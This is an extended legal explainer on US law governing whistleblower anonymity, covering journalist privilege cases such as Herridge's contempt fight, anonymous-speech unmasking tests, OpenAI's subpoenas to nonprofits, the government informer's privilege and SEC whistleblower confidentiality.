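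The engineer's lawyer might write to the manufacturer's board on behalf of "an employee", describing the altered test and explaining why the client thinks it was fraud. The board would then know what the client told the lawyer and lack only the client's name. That is close to *Baird*. In *NLRB v. Harvey* (1965), the Fourth Circuit accepted that a client's name can be privileged when so much of the communication has already been revealed that naming the client would complete the disclosure. The manufacturer would answer that the facts were never confidential because the engineer wanted the lawyer to pass them on, and that a lawyer who merely forwards a spreadsheet is acting as a courier. The engineer's position is much stronger if the lawyer gave advice, for instance about whether the conduct was illegal and how to report it. The question matters to anyone using the US securities regulator's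 procedure for anonymous tips, which requires a lawyer to submit them.

### Journalists before a grand jury

US courts call a journalist's right to protect a source the "reporter's privilege". The Supreme Court has considered it once, in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). One of the journalists in that case, Paul Branzburg, had watched two people in Kentucky make hashish and written about it. By five votes to four, the Court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press didn't excuse journalists from answering a grand jury's questions about crimes they had seen. It found too little evidence that subpoenaing journalists in this way would seriously reduce the flow of news.

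Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote in *Branzburg* but wrote separately that the ruling was limited. He thought a judge could still protect a journalist whose evidence had only a "remote and tenuous relationship" to the investigation, or whom the authorities had no legitimate need to question. Lower courts have relied heavily on his opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), at least eight federal circuits now recognise some qualified privilege, while at least one reads *Branzburg* as ruling it out. But no circuit seems to apply the privilege to grand jury testimony unless prosecutors issued the subpoena in bad faith.

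State shield laws protect journalists' sources, in some states absolutely. They generally apply in state courts, and in federal courts when the case is there only because the parties come from different states. Federal privilege law usually governs claims under federal law, which is why the Tennessee hospital in *Allgood* could not rely on its state privilege. Congress has considered a federal shield law since at least the 1970s but has never passed one.

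A source can't know in advance how much protection a journalist will have. If a pump manufacturer sued in a state court over a leaked spreadsheet, the journalist might have an absolute right to stay silent. If the same company brought a trade-secret claim under federal law, the journalist would probably have only a qualified privilege.

### The Herridge case

Catherine Herridge's contempt case shows that the qualified privilege can fail to protect a journalist in a civil lawsuit even when she isn't being sued. Yanping Chen, a Chinese-born US citizen, founded a university in Virginia that taught military students with help from a Defense Department tuition programme. In 2010 the FBI began investigating statements on her immigration forms, and in 2016 prosecutors decided not to charge her. The next year Fox News reported allegations that she had concealed past work for the Chinese military.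 It published the FBI's record of an interview with her daughter and photographs that the FBI had seized from her home. Herridge wrote the print versions of the reports.

Chen sued the FBI and other agencies under the Privacy Act, which forbids agencies from disclosing certain records about people without their consent. To win damages, she had to show that the violation was intentional or wilful, which is hard without knowing who committed it. She took 18 depositions of current and former government employees, collected declarations from 22 officials and issued more than a dozen subpoenas to third parties, but none of this identified the leaker. In 2022 she subpoenaed Herridge and Fox. The judge ordered Herridge to answer first and let Chen renew her demands on Fox later if she needed to. Herridge refused at a deposition in September 2023, partly because she had to be in contempt before she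 could appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order in September 2025. Judge Katsas (2025), in *Chen v. FBI*, explained that a litigant can overcome the privilege by showing that the source's identity is crucial to the case and that she has exhausted every reasonable alternative. Herridge didn't dispute that Chen had done both. She asked the court to also weigh the public importance of the story against what Chen stood to gain, which might be only $1,000. The court held that its 2005 decision in *Lee v. Department of Justice* ruled this out. It said a judge could refuse to unmask a source for a frivolous claim, but that a claim for a small sum isn't necessarily frivolous.

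The balancing that Herridge wanted would matter a great deal to whistleblowers, because under the D.C. Circuit's test a judge doesn't consider whether the source exposed a fraud or merely damaged someone who was never charged. When a lawsuit is about the leak itself, the leaker's name will nearly always be crucial to the case. The second requirement, that the plaintiff first try other ways to identify the source, gives more protection, but much less against an employer than against someone like Chen. Chen had to question people across several agencies, while the pump manufacturer would have to question only three of its own employees.

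The journalist would have a better chance of protecting the source if the injured worker were seeking the name. The worker's lawyers want to prove that the pump was dangerous and that the company knew. They could use the spreadsheet and question the managers, so they would struggle to show that they also needed the source's name.

The contempt order fined Herridge $800 a day. The judge suspended the fine during the first appeal, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chen v. FBI* (2024) records the later events. On 26 June 2026 the Supreme Court granted Herridge a temporary stay, which lasted six days. The Court then refused a longer one, according to its docket for *No. 25A1448* (2026). Chen asked the trial judge to enforce the fine, to increase it if Herridge still refused, and to forbid anyone else to help her pay. On 7 August the judge suspended the fine again while Herridge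 asks the Supreme Court to hear her case. Herridge also got back the $14,400 she had paid, 18 days' worth of fines, according to Stern's *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (2026).

Stern works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation and wants the Court to take the case. He wrote in late November that the Court could decide whether to take it as soon as December. The case was still open on 2 December, when City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism* (2026) appeared. If the Court declines, the fines resume, and the judge could eventually jail Herridge. Judith Miller, who wrote the City Journal article, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to name a source to a grand jury. She got out after the source released her from her promise of confidentiality.

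### The *New York Times* subpoenas

The D.C. Circuit rejected Miller's appeal. The three judges agreed that she had no First Amendment privilege under *Branzburg*, but disagreed about whether federal judges should recognise a common-law privilege, one made by courts rather than by the Constitution or a statute. One judge thought such a privilege could protect a source whose leak was less harmful or more newsworthy than the one in her case.

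In *New York Times v. Gonzales* (2006), prosecutors wanted journalists' phone records to find out who had told the journalists about plans to freeze the assets of two organisations suspected of funding terrorism. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, also found no First Amendment privilege on those facts. It said that any common-law privilege would be qualified and that the government had overcome it. A dissenting judge argued that prosecutors in leak investigations can almost always say that they need the journalist's evidence and can't get it elsewhere, as the usual test requires, because the journalist probably witnessed the crime rather than merely having information about it. The judge wanted prosecutors also to show that keeping the source secret would be against the public interest.

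In July 2026 prosecutors in New York didn't get as far as making that argument. On 8 and 9 July the *New York Times* reported that President Trump had switched planes on a foreign trip after the Secret Service raised concerns about his new jet, a gift from Qatar. On 10 July the Justice Department subpoenaed several of the paper's journalists to testify before a grand jury. It also subpoenaed phone companies for the call records of the journalists, two of their spouses and one journalist's mother.

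Bower (2026), in *The Subpoena Detective*, describes the hearing on 23 July. Under Justice Department regulations, prosecutors should make "all reasonable attempts" to get the information elsewhere before they subpoena a journalist. Judge Arun Subramanian also treated *Gonzales* as requiring proof that no other source was available. Sean Buckley, for the government, conceded that it hadn't yet taken some investigative steps, so it couldn't meet that requirement. Buckley asked for a two-week pause, but the judge told him to withdraw the subpoenas or see them quashed. He withdrew them after a five-minute recess.

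The phone records were probably the greater danger to the source, because a phone company has little reason to refuse a demand and accept the consequences, as a journalist can. On 14 July a prosecutor asked another judge to forbid one company from telling a journalist about the subpoena it had received. In his application, he affirmed under penalty of perjury that the investigation wasn't public, though a department spokesperson had confirmed it to the *Times* three days earlier. He also didn't mention that the records belonged to a journalist. The judge granted the order. The *Times*'s lawyers learned of the phone subpoenas on 17 July, when the government decided it should tell them. If the government had waited longer, the companies might have handed over a list of everyone who had called or texted the journalists.

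The paper's lawyers said the subpoenas were retaliation for coverage that had embarrassed the president. A department spokesperson said afterwards that the judge had blocked a grand jury from hearing "core evidence in a national security investigation" and that the investigation would continue, according to ABC7 Chicago's *DOJ agrees to withdraw subpoenas for New York Times journalists* (2026). By 25 July the judge had ordered prosecutors to produce internal communications, according to Deese's *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (2026).

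The withdrawal is a weak precedent because the judge never ruled on the motion to quash. The government can issue new subpoenas once it has tried other methods, though it agreed to bring any dispute about them to the same judge. Its lawyers also want to preserve the argument that *Gonzales* is the wrong test, because the Fourth Circuit rejected that approach in *Sterling*. The Congressional Research Service reads *Gonzales* more narrowly than the judge did, as a ruling limited to its facts that never decided whether a common-law privilege exists. A prosecutor who tried other methods first, perhaps in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, might well have got the names.

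### Unmasking an anonymous post

Whistleblowers sometimes publish what they know online under a pseudonym. The website usually has an email address for the poster and the IP address they posted from, and an internet provider can match the IP address to a customer. Identifying the poster can therefore take two subpoenas, one to the website and one to the provider.

The federal Stored Communications Act bars email and messaging providers from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed an email provider for messages to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to websites that covered the company. A California appeal court held that the Act barred the subpoena. It also held that the state's shield law protected the websites' publishers, and that Apple should have questioned its own employees under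 oath first. But the Act lets a provider disclose an account holder's identity to a private litigant, so it doesn't protect a whistleblower when the employer wants only their identity.

The protection for identities comes mainly from the First Amendment, which covers anonymous speech. The best-known test is from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey case in which a software company sued people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. Before a court will order a site to identify the speaker, the company must

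1. try to notify the speaker, for example by posting on the same board, and allow time for a response;
2. set out the exact statements it is suing over;
3. produce enough evidence to support each element of its claim; and
4. persuade the judge that the strength of its case and its need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had no good evidence that the posts had harmed it.

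In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware sued over anonymous comments about his character and mental state. The trial judge would have unmasked the author because the claim was made in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this standard was far too easy to meet, since people could sue merely to identify their critics. It required notice to the author and enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge ends a case that has too little evidence to go to trial. The plaintiff needn't prove things that depend on knowing who the speaker is, such as the speaker's state of mind. The court left out *Dendrite*'s final balancing step because it thought the evidence requirement already struck that balance. The councillor lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the comments as statements of fact.

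The difference between the two tests matters most when the employer has a strong case. An employer with enough evidence gets the speaker's name under *Cahill*, but under *Dendrite* the judge can still refuse, for example because the speaker has good reason to fear retaliation. Some states require less than either test, such as Virginia, where a good-faith basis for the claim can be enough under a state statute.

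Employers have used these procedures to try to identify staff who reviewed them anonymously. Glassdoor is a website where employees post anonymous reviews of their employers. Machine Zone, a mobile game maker, claimed that one review broke a confidentiality agreement by revealing information about its technology. A trial judge ordered Glassdoor to identify the author, but in *Glassdoor v. Superior Court* (2017), a California appeal court reversed the order. The court let Glassdoor assert the reviewer's First Amendment rights, and held that Machine Zone hadn't produced enough evidence that the review disclosed anything confidential.

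That result gives a whistleblower only limited protection. If the engineer wrote on Glassdoor that managers alter pressure tests, and the manufacturer sued for defamation, it would need some evidence that the statement was false, which would be difficult to produce if the statement were true. A claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement doesn't require the statement to be false, and the more precisely the engineer described the test, the easier it would be to show that the review revealed company information. Courts are often reluctant to enforce secrecy about illegal conduct, so the engineer might have other defences, but might have to raise them after losing anonymity. A vague review is safer but much less useful to anyone trying to fix the pumps.

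*Dendrite* and *Cahill* also assume that the speaker is the person being sued. The injured worker might want the engineer only as a witness. The federal court in Seattle set a stricter test for that situation in *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001). The litigant must be acting in good faith, the name must be directly and materially relevant to a core claim or defence, and the information must be unavailable elsewhere. This test is close to the one for journalists' sources in civil cases.

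### Reviewers and grand juries

Glassdoor did much worse against a grand jury the same year. Federal prosecutors in Arizona were investigating whether a contractor that ran healthcare programmes for the Department of Veterans Affairs had defrauded the government. Employees had posted Glassdoor reviews accusing the contractor of unethical practices. The prosecutors wanted to talk to the reviewers as possible witnesses, so they subpoenaed Glassdoor for identifying information, eventually limiting the demand to eight reviews. Glassdoor refused, and the trial judge held it in contempt.

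The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in November 2017. Glassdoor wanted the court to make the government show a compelling interest and a substantial connection between that interest and the reviewers' names. The court applied *Branzburg* instead, reasoning that anonymous reviewers had no stronger claim to anonymity than journalists' sources. Unless the investigation was in bad faith, Glassdoor had to comply. Prosecutors didn't have to produce evidence of wrongdoing by anyone, notify the reviewers or show that they had tried other witnesses.

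The government was investigating the kind of conduct these reviewers had complained about, and grand jury secrecy would have kept their names from the contractor, at least until a trial. But they had chosen to warn other job seekers anonymously, not to become witnesses in a fraud case, and the court's test gave them no say.

A sealed case at the D.C. Circuit is now testing the bad-faith exception. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes the case on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that has filed a brief supporting a user of the discussion site Reddit. The user commented anonymously on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. The Department of Homeland Security tried to identify the user with an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues under its own authority, but withdrew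 it when the user challenged it in court. The government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information, and the user challenged that too.

The government's switch to a grand jury is suspicious because it let the government avoid defending its first subpoena and gave it an easier legal standard to meet. The switch doesn't prove bad faith, since a prosecutor could have had a real crime to investigate all along. The case is sealed, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. A finding of bad faith could give platforms a practical way to resist such subpoenas, but in most cases the person trying to prove an improper purpose can't see the investigation.

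### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also often hear from insiders, but they have less protection than lawyers or journalists. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of them during its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was challenging its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The demands covered donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

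Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in August, one for Encode and one for himself. The recipients said OpenAI also wanted private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said his subpoena asked for communications with journalists and lawmakers, as well as the names of former OpenAI employees the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Those names would have shown OpenAI who was most likely to have told outsiders about problems inside the company.

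According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors had funded or coordinated with its critics. He also said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested changes to harmonise it with other standards. The groups denied taking money from Musk and called the subpoenas intimidation. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He added that insurers had since turned the group down because of the news coverage.

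Kwon's explanation could justify asking about Musk's money, but it is much harder to see how it justifies asking about former employees or a bill unrelated to Musk's lawsuit. The groups could object on grounds of relevance and burden, like any other recipient. They could also rely on freedom of association, which the Ninth Circuit used in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) to protect a political campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. But that ruling concerned private discussions of strategy within a campaign, and an email from an OpenAI engineer to an advocacy group isn't obviously one of those.

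A small group may also be unable to afford to contest a subpoena. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who said that complying would require expensive searches, that moving to quash would cost about as much, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

The court had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to acquire the company, but Johnston learned that the court seemed sceptical of OpenAI's wider demands, and lawyers told him he didn't have to produce everything. Calvin wrote in October 2025 that the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence had criticised OpenAI's conduct in discovery more generally. Encode had sent OpenAI a written objection refusing to hand over its private communications, so OpenAI would have had to go to court to get them. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection.

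## The informer's privilege of government agencies

Government agencies can withhold a whistleblower's name under the informer's privilege, which companies, journalists and advocacy groups generally can't claim. An agency can use it even in a lawsuit it filed. English judges had developed a similar rule by the nineteenth century. The modern American version comes from a heroin case but also protects workers who report unpaid overtime.

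### An informer who took part in the crime

One night in August 1954, a Chicago police officer hid in the trunk of a Cadillac driven by an informer whom prosecutors later identified only as "John Doe". Albert Roviaro got in, told Doe where to drive and, when they stopped, picked up a small package beside a tree and seemed to put it in the car. The package contained heroin. At trial, the officer described the conversation he had overheard, and a federal agent described the delivery. Prosecutors didn't call Doe to testify and refused to say who he was. The judge accepted the refusal, convicted Roviaro and sentenced him to two years in prison.

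In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It said that the privilege encourages people to report crimes by protecting their anonymity, but that it must give way when the informer's name is "relevant and helpful to the defense of an accused" or essential to a fair decision. The Court required judges to weigh, case by case, the public interest in the flow of information to the government against the accused's right to prepare a defence, taking into account the charge, the possible defences and what the informer might say.

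Doe's role mattered because he was the only other participant in the alleged crime. He might have admitted that he had lured Roviaro into the deal. He might also have said that Roviaro didn't know what was in the package, which could have defeated a charge of knowingly transporting heroin. At the police station, Doe had denied having seen Roviaro before. Since prosecutors had used the overheard conversation against Roviaro, the defence needed the one other person who could explain or contradict it.

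Justice Tom Clark dissented. He thought the evidence showed that Roviaro already knew who Doe was, and pointed out that the defence lawyer had suggested a name in court and said the person was dead. The majority agreed that the privilege ends if the informer dies or if those with cause to resent the report learn who made it. But the trial judge had made no finding that Roviaro knew the name, and the Court wouldn't assume it.

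### A tip that led police to the evidence

Ten years later, the Court decided *McCray v. Illinois* (1967). An informer had told Chicago police that McCray was carrying drugs, pointed him out in the street and left. The officers searched McCray and found heroin. He wanted the informer's name so that he could challenge the search, which was lawful only if the police had probable cause, meaning a good enough reason to suspect him. One officer testified that the informer had given him accurate tips at least 15 times, and another put the number at 20 or 25.

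The Court held that the Constitution didn't entitle McCray to the informer's name. The officers had explained under cross-examination why they trusted the informer, and the hearing concerned only the legality of the search. McCray had the heroin on him regardless of who had tipped off the police. The Court also quoted a New Jersey judge, who argued that if defendants could get an informer's name just by asking, they would all ask, because they would have nothing to lose and the state might have to give up its evidence to protect the source.

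Many workplace whistleblowers are closer to McCray's informer than to Roviaro's. Suppose the pump engineer gives investigators the altered spreadsheet, and they use it to get a search warrant and find the original test data on the company's server. Prosecutors can then build their case on the data. The engineer's name becomes much more important to the defence if the accused manager says the engineer altered the result, or if the engineer helped alter it on the manager's orders.

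### Naming the source or dropping the case

Prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the accused, a duty the Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The duty covers evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. If the engineer first told investigators that someone other than the manager had altered the test, prosecutors might be unable to disclose that statement without revealing who made it.

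The Sixth Amendment also gives the accused a right to confront prosecution witnesses. In *Smith v. Illinois* (1968), an informer testified under a false name, and the trial judge stopped the defence from asking for his real name and address. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but judges can still restrict such questions when a witness is in danger. Prosecutors usually can't avoid cross-examination by reading out an informer's statements to the police instead of calling the informer to testify, because the right generally covers those statements too.

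In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), a union president convicted of falsely swearing that he wasn't a communist had asked for the reports that government witnesses gave the FBI. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse, and that the government had to produce the reports or drop the case. Congress responded with the Jencks Act, under which prosecutors don't have to hand over a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified for them. If prosecutors then refuse, the judge must strike the testimony or declare a mistrial.

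The government can therefore nearly always protect a source if it is willing to lose the evidence or the charge. Justice Clark wrote in his *Roviaro* dissent that the government was already abandoning many prosecutions to protect informers. But prosecutors make that decision, and a whistleblower who wants the charges dropped usually can't force them to drop them.

Judges sometimes look for a compromise. According to the Department of Justice's 1990 brief in *Herrero v. United States*, a trial judge forbade a defence lawyer to share certain information about a confidential informant with his client. This resembles an "attorney eyes only" order in a civil case, but it is harder to justify when the client could go to prison and may be the only person who knows whether the informant is lying.

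### Workers who complain to the Labor Department

Some of the most useful rulings for ordinary employees come from lawsuits by the Labor Department, which enforces federal wage law. In one, the employer, On Shore Quality Control Specialists, said its staff weren't entitled to overtime because they did administrative work. The department had agreed in 1981 but changed its view after a second investigation in 1983 and sued. On Shore demanded a list of everyone who had given the department information about it. The department refused, so the trial judge dismissed the case.

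In *Brock v. On Shore Quality Control Specialists, Inc.* (1987), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the dismissal. It weighed the public's interest in enforcing the law, the informers' right to protection from retaliation and the employer's need to prepare for trial. Knowing who had talked to the government wouldn't help On Shore prove what work the employees did, which was the issue for trial. The department had already told the company which employees it thought should get back pay and how much.

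On Shore also argued that it was asking only for the names of people who had given information, some of whom might have supported the company, and not for the names of informers. The court replied that such a list would let the employer work out who had complained. The OSHRC, a commission that hears disputes over workplace-safety citations, later relied on this reasoning in a case against Birdair. It protected everyone the inspector had promised confidentiality, except supervisors, whether or not they had accused the company of anything.

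*Dole v. Local 1942, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (1989) sets out most clearly who has to prove what. Edward Keller had complained to the Labor Department about a rule that disqualified him from running in a union election. When the department sued, the union asked for the names of other members who had helped the department's investigators. It hoped to find that someone had complained before Keller, which it thought would make the lawsuit too late. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two other Midwestern states, held that the union didn't need the names because another member's complaint couldn't affect Keller's rights.

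Under *Dole*, the government doesn't have to show that retaliation is likely before it can claim the privilege. The opposing party has to show that it needs the names for its case and that its need outweighs the reasons for secrecy. Speculation that an informer might know something useful isn't enough. This test is far more favourable to whistleblowers than the ordinary rule for protective orders, under which the person who wants secrecy must show a specific and serious injury. The trial judge had offered to let only the union's lawyers see the names, but the Seventh Circuit rejected that because informers' welfare shouldn't depend on "counsel neither known nor trusted by them".

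The department had given the union a list of 25 people who knew about the dispute, including six ordinary members, without saying whether it had interviewed any of them. The pension fund that sued Arbitron similarly gave a list of 83 people, but the court made it identify its 11 informants. The fund couldn't claim the informer's privilege because its informants had talked to private lawyers.

An employer can also try to find informers by questioning workers under oath. The FEC's *Dole v. International Association Managers* page describes a wage case in which defence lawyers asked two former employees about their communications with the Labor Department and the Federal Election Commission. Both refused to answer, citing the privilege, and the employer asked the court to compel them. The risk is greater in a private lawsuit, where the government may not be present to object. In December 2023,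 a federal court in New York let the Department of Labor intervene in a private lawsuit to assert the privilege. Its lawyers then attended the depositions and objected to questions that might have revealed informers.

### Why witnesses usually lose their anonymity

The Labor Department can sometimes win a case while keeping most of its informers anonymous. In *In re Perez* (2014), it had sued Washington State's social services department over unpaid overtime for nearly 2,000 social workers. About 50 had spoken to investigators before the lawsuit, and another 350 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Of these 400, 150 agreed to let the Labor Department name them, and it planned to prove its case with their testimony as a representative sample.

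The department gave the state the other 250 workers' statements after removing their names, contact details, offices, dates of employment and any job titles that seemed unique. The state wanted the missing details to show that conditions varied between offices. The Ninth Circuit refused because the state already knew who the 150 witnesses were and had its own employment records for everybody else. It also rejected the trial judge's view that only people who had spoken before the lawsuit could count as informers.

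The state had promised not to retaliate, but the court doubted that the state could monitor 42 supervisors closely enough to keep that promise. The Labor Department had promised workers only that it would keep their names confidential unless they agreed to disclosure or a court ordered it. Removing names and offices protects workers' identities fairly well when there are 2,000 employees, but it would do very little to protect one of three engineers who saw a pressure test.

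A government agency usually has to name any informer who will testify before the trial begins, because the employer needs time to question the informer and check their account. Federal rules normally require each side to list its trial witnesses at least 30 days in advance, and a judge can set a much earlier deadline.

In *In re Walsh*, a 2021 wage case against a plastering company, the Labor Department wanted to wait until 75 days before trial to name its witnesses. The trial judge ordered it to name them before summary judgment motions were due, so that the company could question them and contest the department's calculation of back pay. The Ninth Circuit let the order stand, although the trial court hadn't set a trial date and the pandemic made it hard to predict one. The department had already agreed to name its witnesses, so the dispute was only about when. But the timing matters to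 witnesses who still work for the defendant, because if the case settles after the deadline, their employer will have learned their names even though they never had to testify.

Some trial judges have given informers less protection than these appeal courts. According to JD Supra, a federal court in New York rejected the privilege in a case against a diner, even for statements by people who weren't going to testify. *Feds Say Discovery Order Exposes Migrants To Retaliation* (Aquino, 2024) reported that a Mississippi court had ordered the Labor Department to disclose informers at a fish farm, some of them migrants who still worked there, and that the department had asked the court to reconsider. An agency can appeal against an order like this, but until the outcome the informers don't know whether their employer will get their names.

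### Reports that the privilege doesn't cover

The government can waive the privilege without the whistleblower's consent. In *Perez*, the Labor Department chose to waive it only for workers who had agreed.

The privilege covers only reports made to officials responsible for enforcing the law in question. An engineer who reports only to the company hotline isn't covered, and one who tells a regulator about a danger that breaks no law may not be either. If an engineer reports to both the hotline and the regulator, the regulator can refuse to name its informer, but the company can't use the privilege to withhold the hotline report.

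Sometimes protection depends on whom a whistleblower contacts. In *Gill v. Gulfstream Park Racing Association, Inc.* (2005), informants accused a racehorse owner of treating his horses illegally. They told an investigative bureau run by the racetracks' trade association, which shared its findings with Florida's racing regulator. The First Circuit held that the bureau hadn't shown that it could claim the privilege under state law, though the privilege would clearly have applied if the informants had gone straight to the regulator. Their protection depended instead on how a judge weighed the interests under Rule 26. By then the bureau had also accidentally sent their names to the owner's lawyer, who had told the owner.

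The privilege also doesn't cover someone who files a formal complaint, as Keller did, because that person has already identified themselves. It covers what an informer said only if the contents would tend to reveal who they are. But an employer's suspicions aren't enough to end it. In *Dole*, the Seventh Circuit said it wouldn't assume a waiver without an express identification, the informer's death or perhaps overwhelming evidence of who the informer was.

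Agencies also have a broader law-enforcement privilege for their investigative records, but it too is weaker once the witnesses' names are known. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Gowrish* (2010), an insider-trading case, a judge ordered the government to produce FBI interview notes, partly because the defendant already knew who the witnesses were.

The informer's privilege can't keep a name from the government itself. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a court to order disclosure of the names of whistleblowers who had alleged safety problems at a nuclear project in Texas. The court refused because of the whistleblowers' First Amendment right of association rather than the informer's privilege, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in the Alyeska pipeline case.

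### Public-records requests

An employer can also request an agency's files without suing anyone, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anybody request federal records. Alyeska used it to ask the Environmental Protection Agency for documents that Alyeska employees had leaked to Charles Hamel, a critic of the company. Hamel had passed them to the agency. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to order their release, partly because the documents could have identified the employees.

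FOIA's main protection for informers is Exemption 7(D). It covers law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to disclose the identity of a confidential source", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*. In criminal and lawful national-security investigations, the exemption also covers the information the source provided.

A source is confidential if the agency promised secrecy or if the circumstances reasonably imply such a promise. In *Landano*, a prisoner requested FBI files from a murder investigation to support his claim that prosecutors had withheld favorable evidence. The FBI wanted courts to presume that anyone who gives it information in a criminal investigation is a confidential source. The Supreme Court unanimously refused in 1993, according to the O'Connor Institute's *United States Department Of Justice et al.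 v. Landano*. Agencies can still argue that particular circumstances, such as the danger of informing on a violent gang, imply a promise of secrecy, but a whistleblower is safer with an express one.

Exemption 7(D) doesn't require the balancing that *Roviaro* does, so a requester's personal need for the name is irrelevant, even if it might help prove their innocence. According to the FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7(D)*, courts have let agencies withhold a source's identity even when the source may have testified at a public trial. The informer's privilege, by contrast, ends once the people who would resent the report know who made it. But an agency can choose not to use the exemption. In *Justice Changes Policy on Exemption 7(D) Disclosure* (1993), the Department of Justice encouraged agencies to release confidential-source information whenever possible.

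### Inspectors general and the False Claims Act

Congress has also written confidentiality rules for particular agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the inspectors general who investigate fraud and waste in federal agencies. Under the Inspector General Act, an inspector general may not identify an agency employee who complains unless the employee consents or the inspector general decides that disclosure is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". A similar provision covers anyone who reports through an inspector general's website.

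The Act doesn't define "unavoidable", and it leaves the decision to the inspector general rather than a judge. An investigator who needs to ask a manager about a meeting that only two people attended might reasonably conclude that disclosure is unavoidable. The Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, has a stricter rule. It may reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent only if this is necessary because of an imminent danger to public health or safety or an imminent crime.

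Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act can receive money, but they usually lose their anonymity. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, as Harry Barko did when he accused KBR. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower usually gets 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. Judges often extend the seal, sometimes for years, and they can let the department show the complaint to the defendant during settlement talks.

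Once the department has decided, the judge normally unseals the complaint, which names the whistleblower as the person bringing the case. Dropping the lawsuit may not prevent this, because courts presume that their records should be public and often consider a general fear of retaliation too weak a reason for secrecy. Some whistleblowers sue through a company set up for the purpose, but the defendant can use discovery to ask who is behind it.

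If the pump manufacturer used falsified test results to sell pumps to the Defense Department, the engineer could sue under the Act and might receive a large reward, but should expect the manufacturer to find out who sued. Reporting the fraud only to the department's inspector general wouldn't earn a reward under the Act, but the engineer would be more likely to stay anonymous.

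## SEC confidentiality rules and their exceptions

The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers but usually reveals their identities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also pays for tips, but whistleblowers don't have to sue, so their names can stay out of court. Congress created the programme in 2010 by adding section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act, and the SEC (2011) adopted Rules 21F-1 to 21F-17 to run it. If a tip leads to a case with penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects.

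### What the SEC may not disclose

Section 21F(h)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78u-6(h)(2)) forbids the SEC and its staff to disclose information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This covers much more than names. For example, a spreadsheet from an altered pressure test would probably count if only three people had ever seen the result. The section also exempts such information from the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC must apply this exemption, whereas an agency can choose not to use the Act's Exemption 7(D).

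Confidentiality depends on how a person submits a tip. Section 21F defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities law violation to the SEC in the way SEC rules prescribe. The current Rule 21F-7, which FindLaw reproduces, grants confidentiality only to people who follow the procedure in Rule 21F-9(a), which requires them to use the SEC's online portal or send Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") by post or fax. The SEC added this condition in 2020, and it does not appear in the 2019 version of the rule in LegalFix's *Confidentiality of submissions*.

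An engineer who only emails an SEC lawyer hasn't met the filing requirement for SEC confidentiality. The engineer has 30 days to file properly and stay eligible for an award, but may have to rely on the informer's privilege to protect their identity until then.

The most important exception concerns the people the SEC accuses. The prohibition applies "unless and until" the SEC is required to disclose the name in a public proceeding to a defendant or, in a case before an administrative judge, a respondent. Some other rule has to require the disclosure, such as the duty to list trial witnesses, because the SEC's lawsuit alone doesn't entitle a defendant to the name. The SEC can first claim the informer's privilege and ask a judge to weigh the defendant's need for the name.

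The statute extends this exception to cases brought by "any entity described in subparagraph (C)", but that subparagraph mentions only the Attorney General. Congress probably meant subparagraph (D), which lists more authorities. Rule 21F-7 applies the exception to any authority that receives the information from the SEC, so a whistleblower's name could also be disclosed in a case brought by a state securities regulator.

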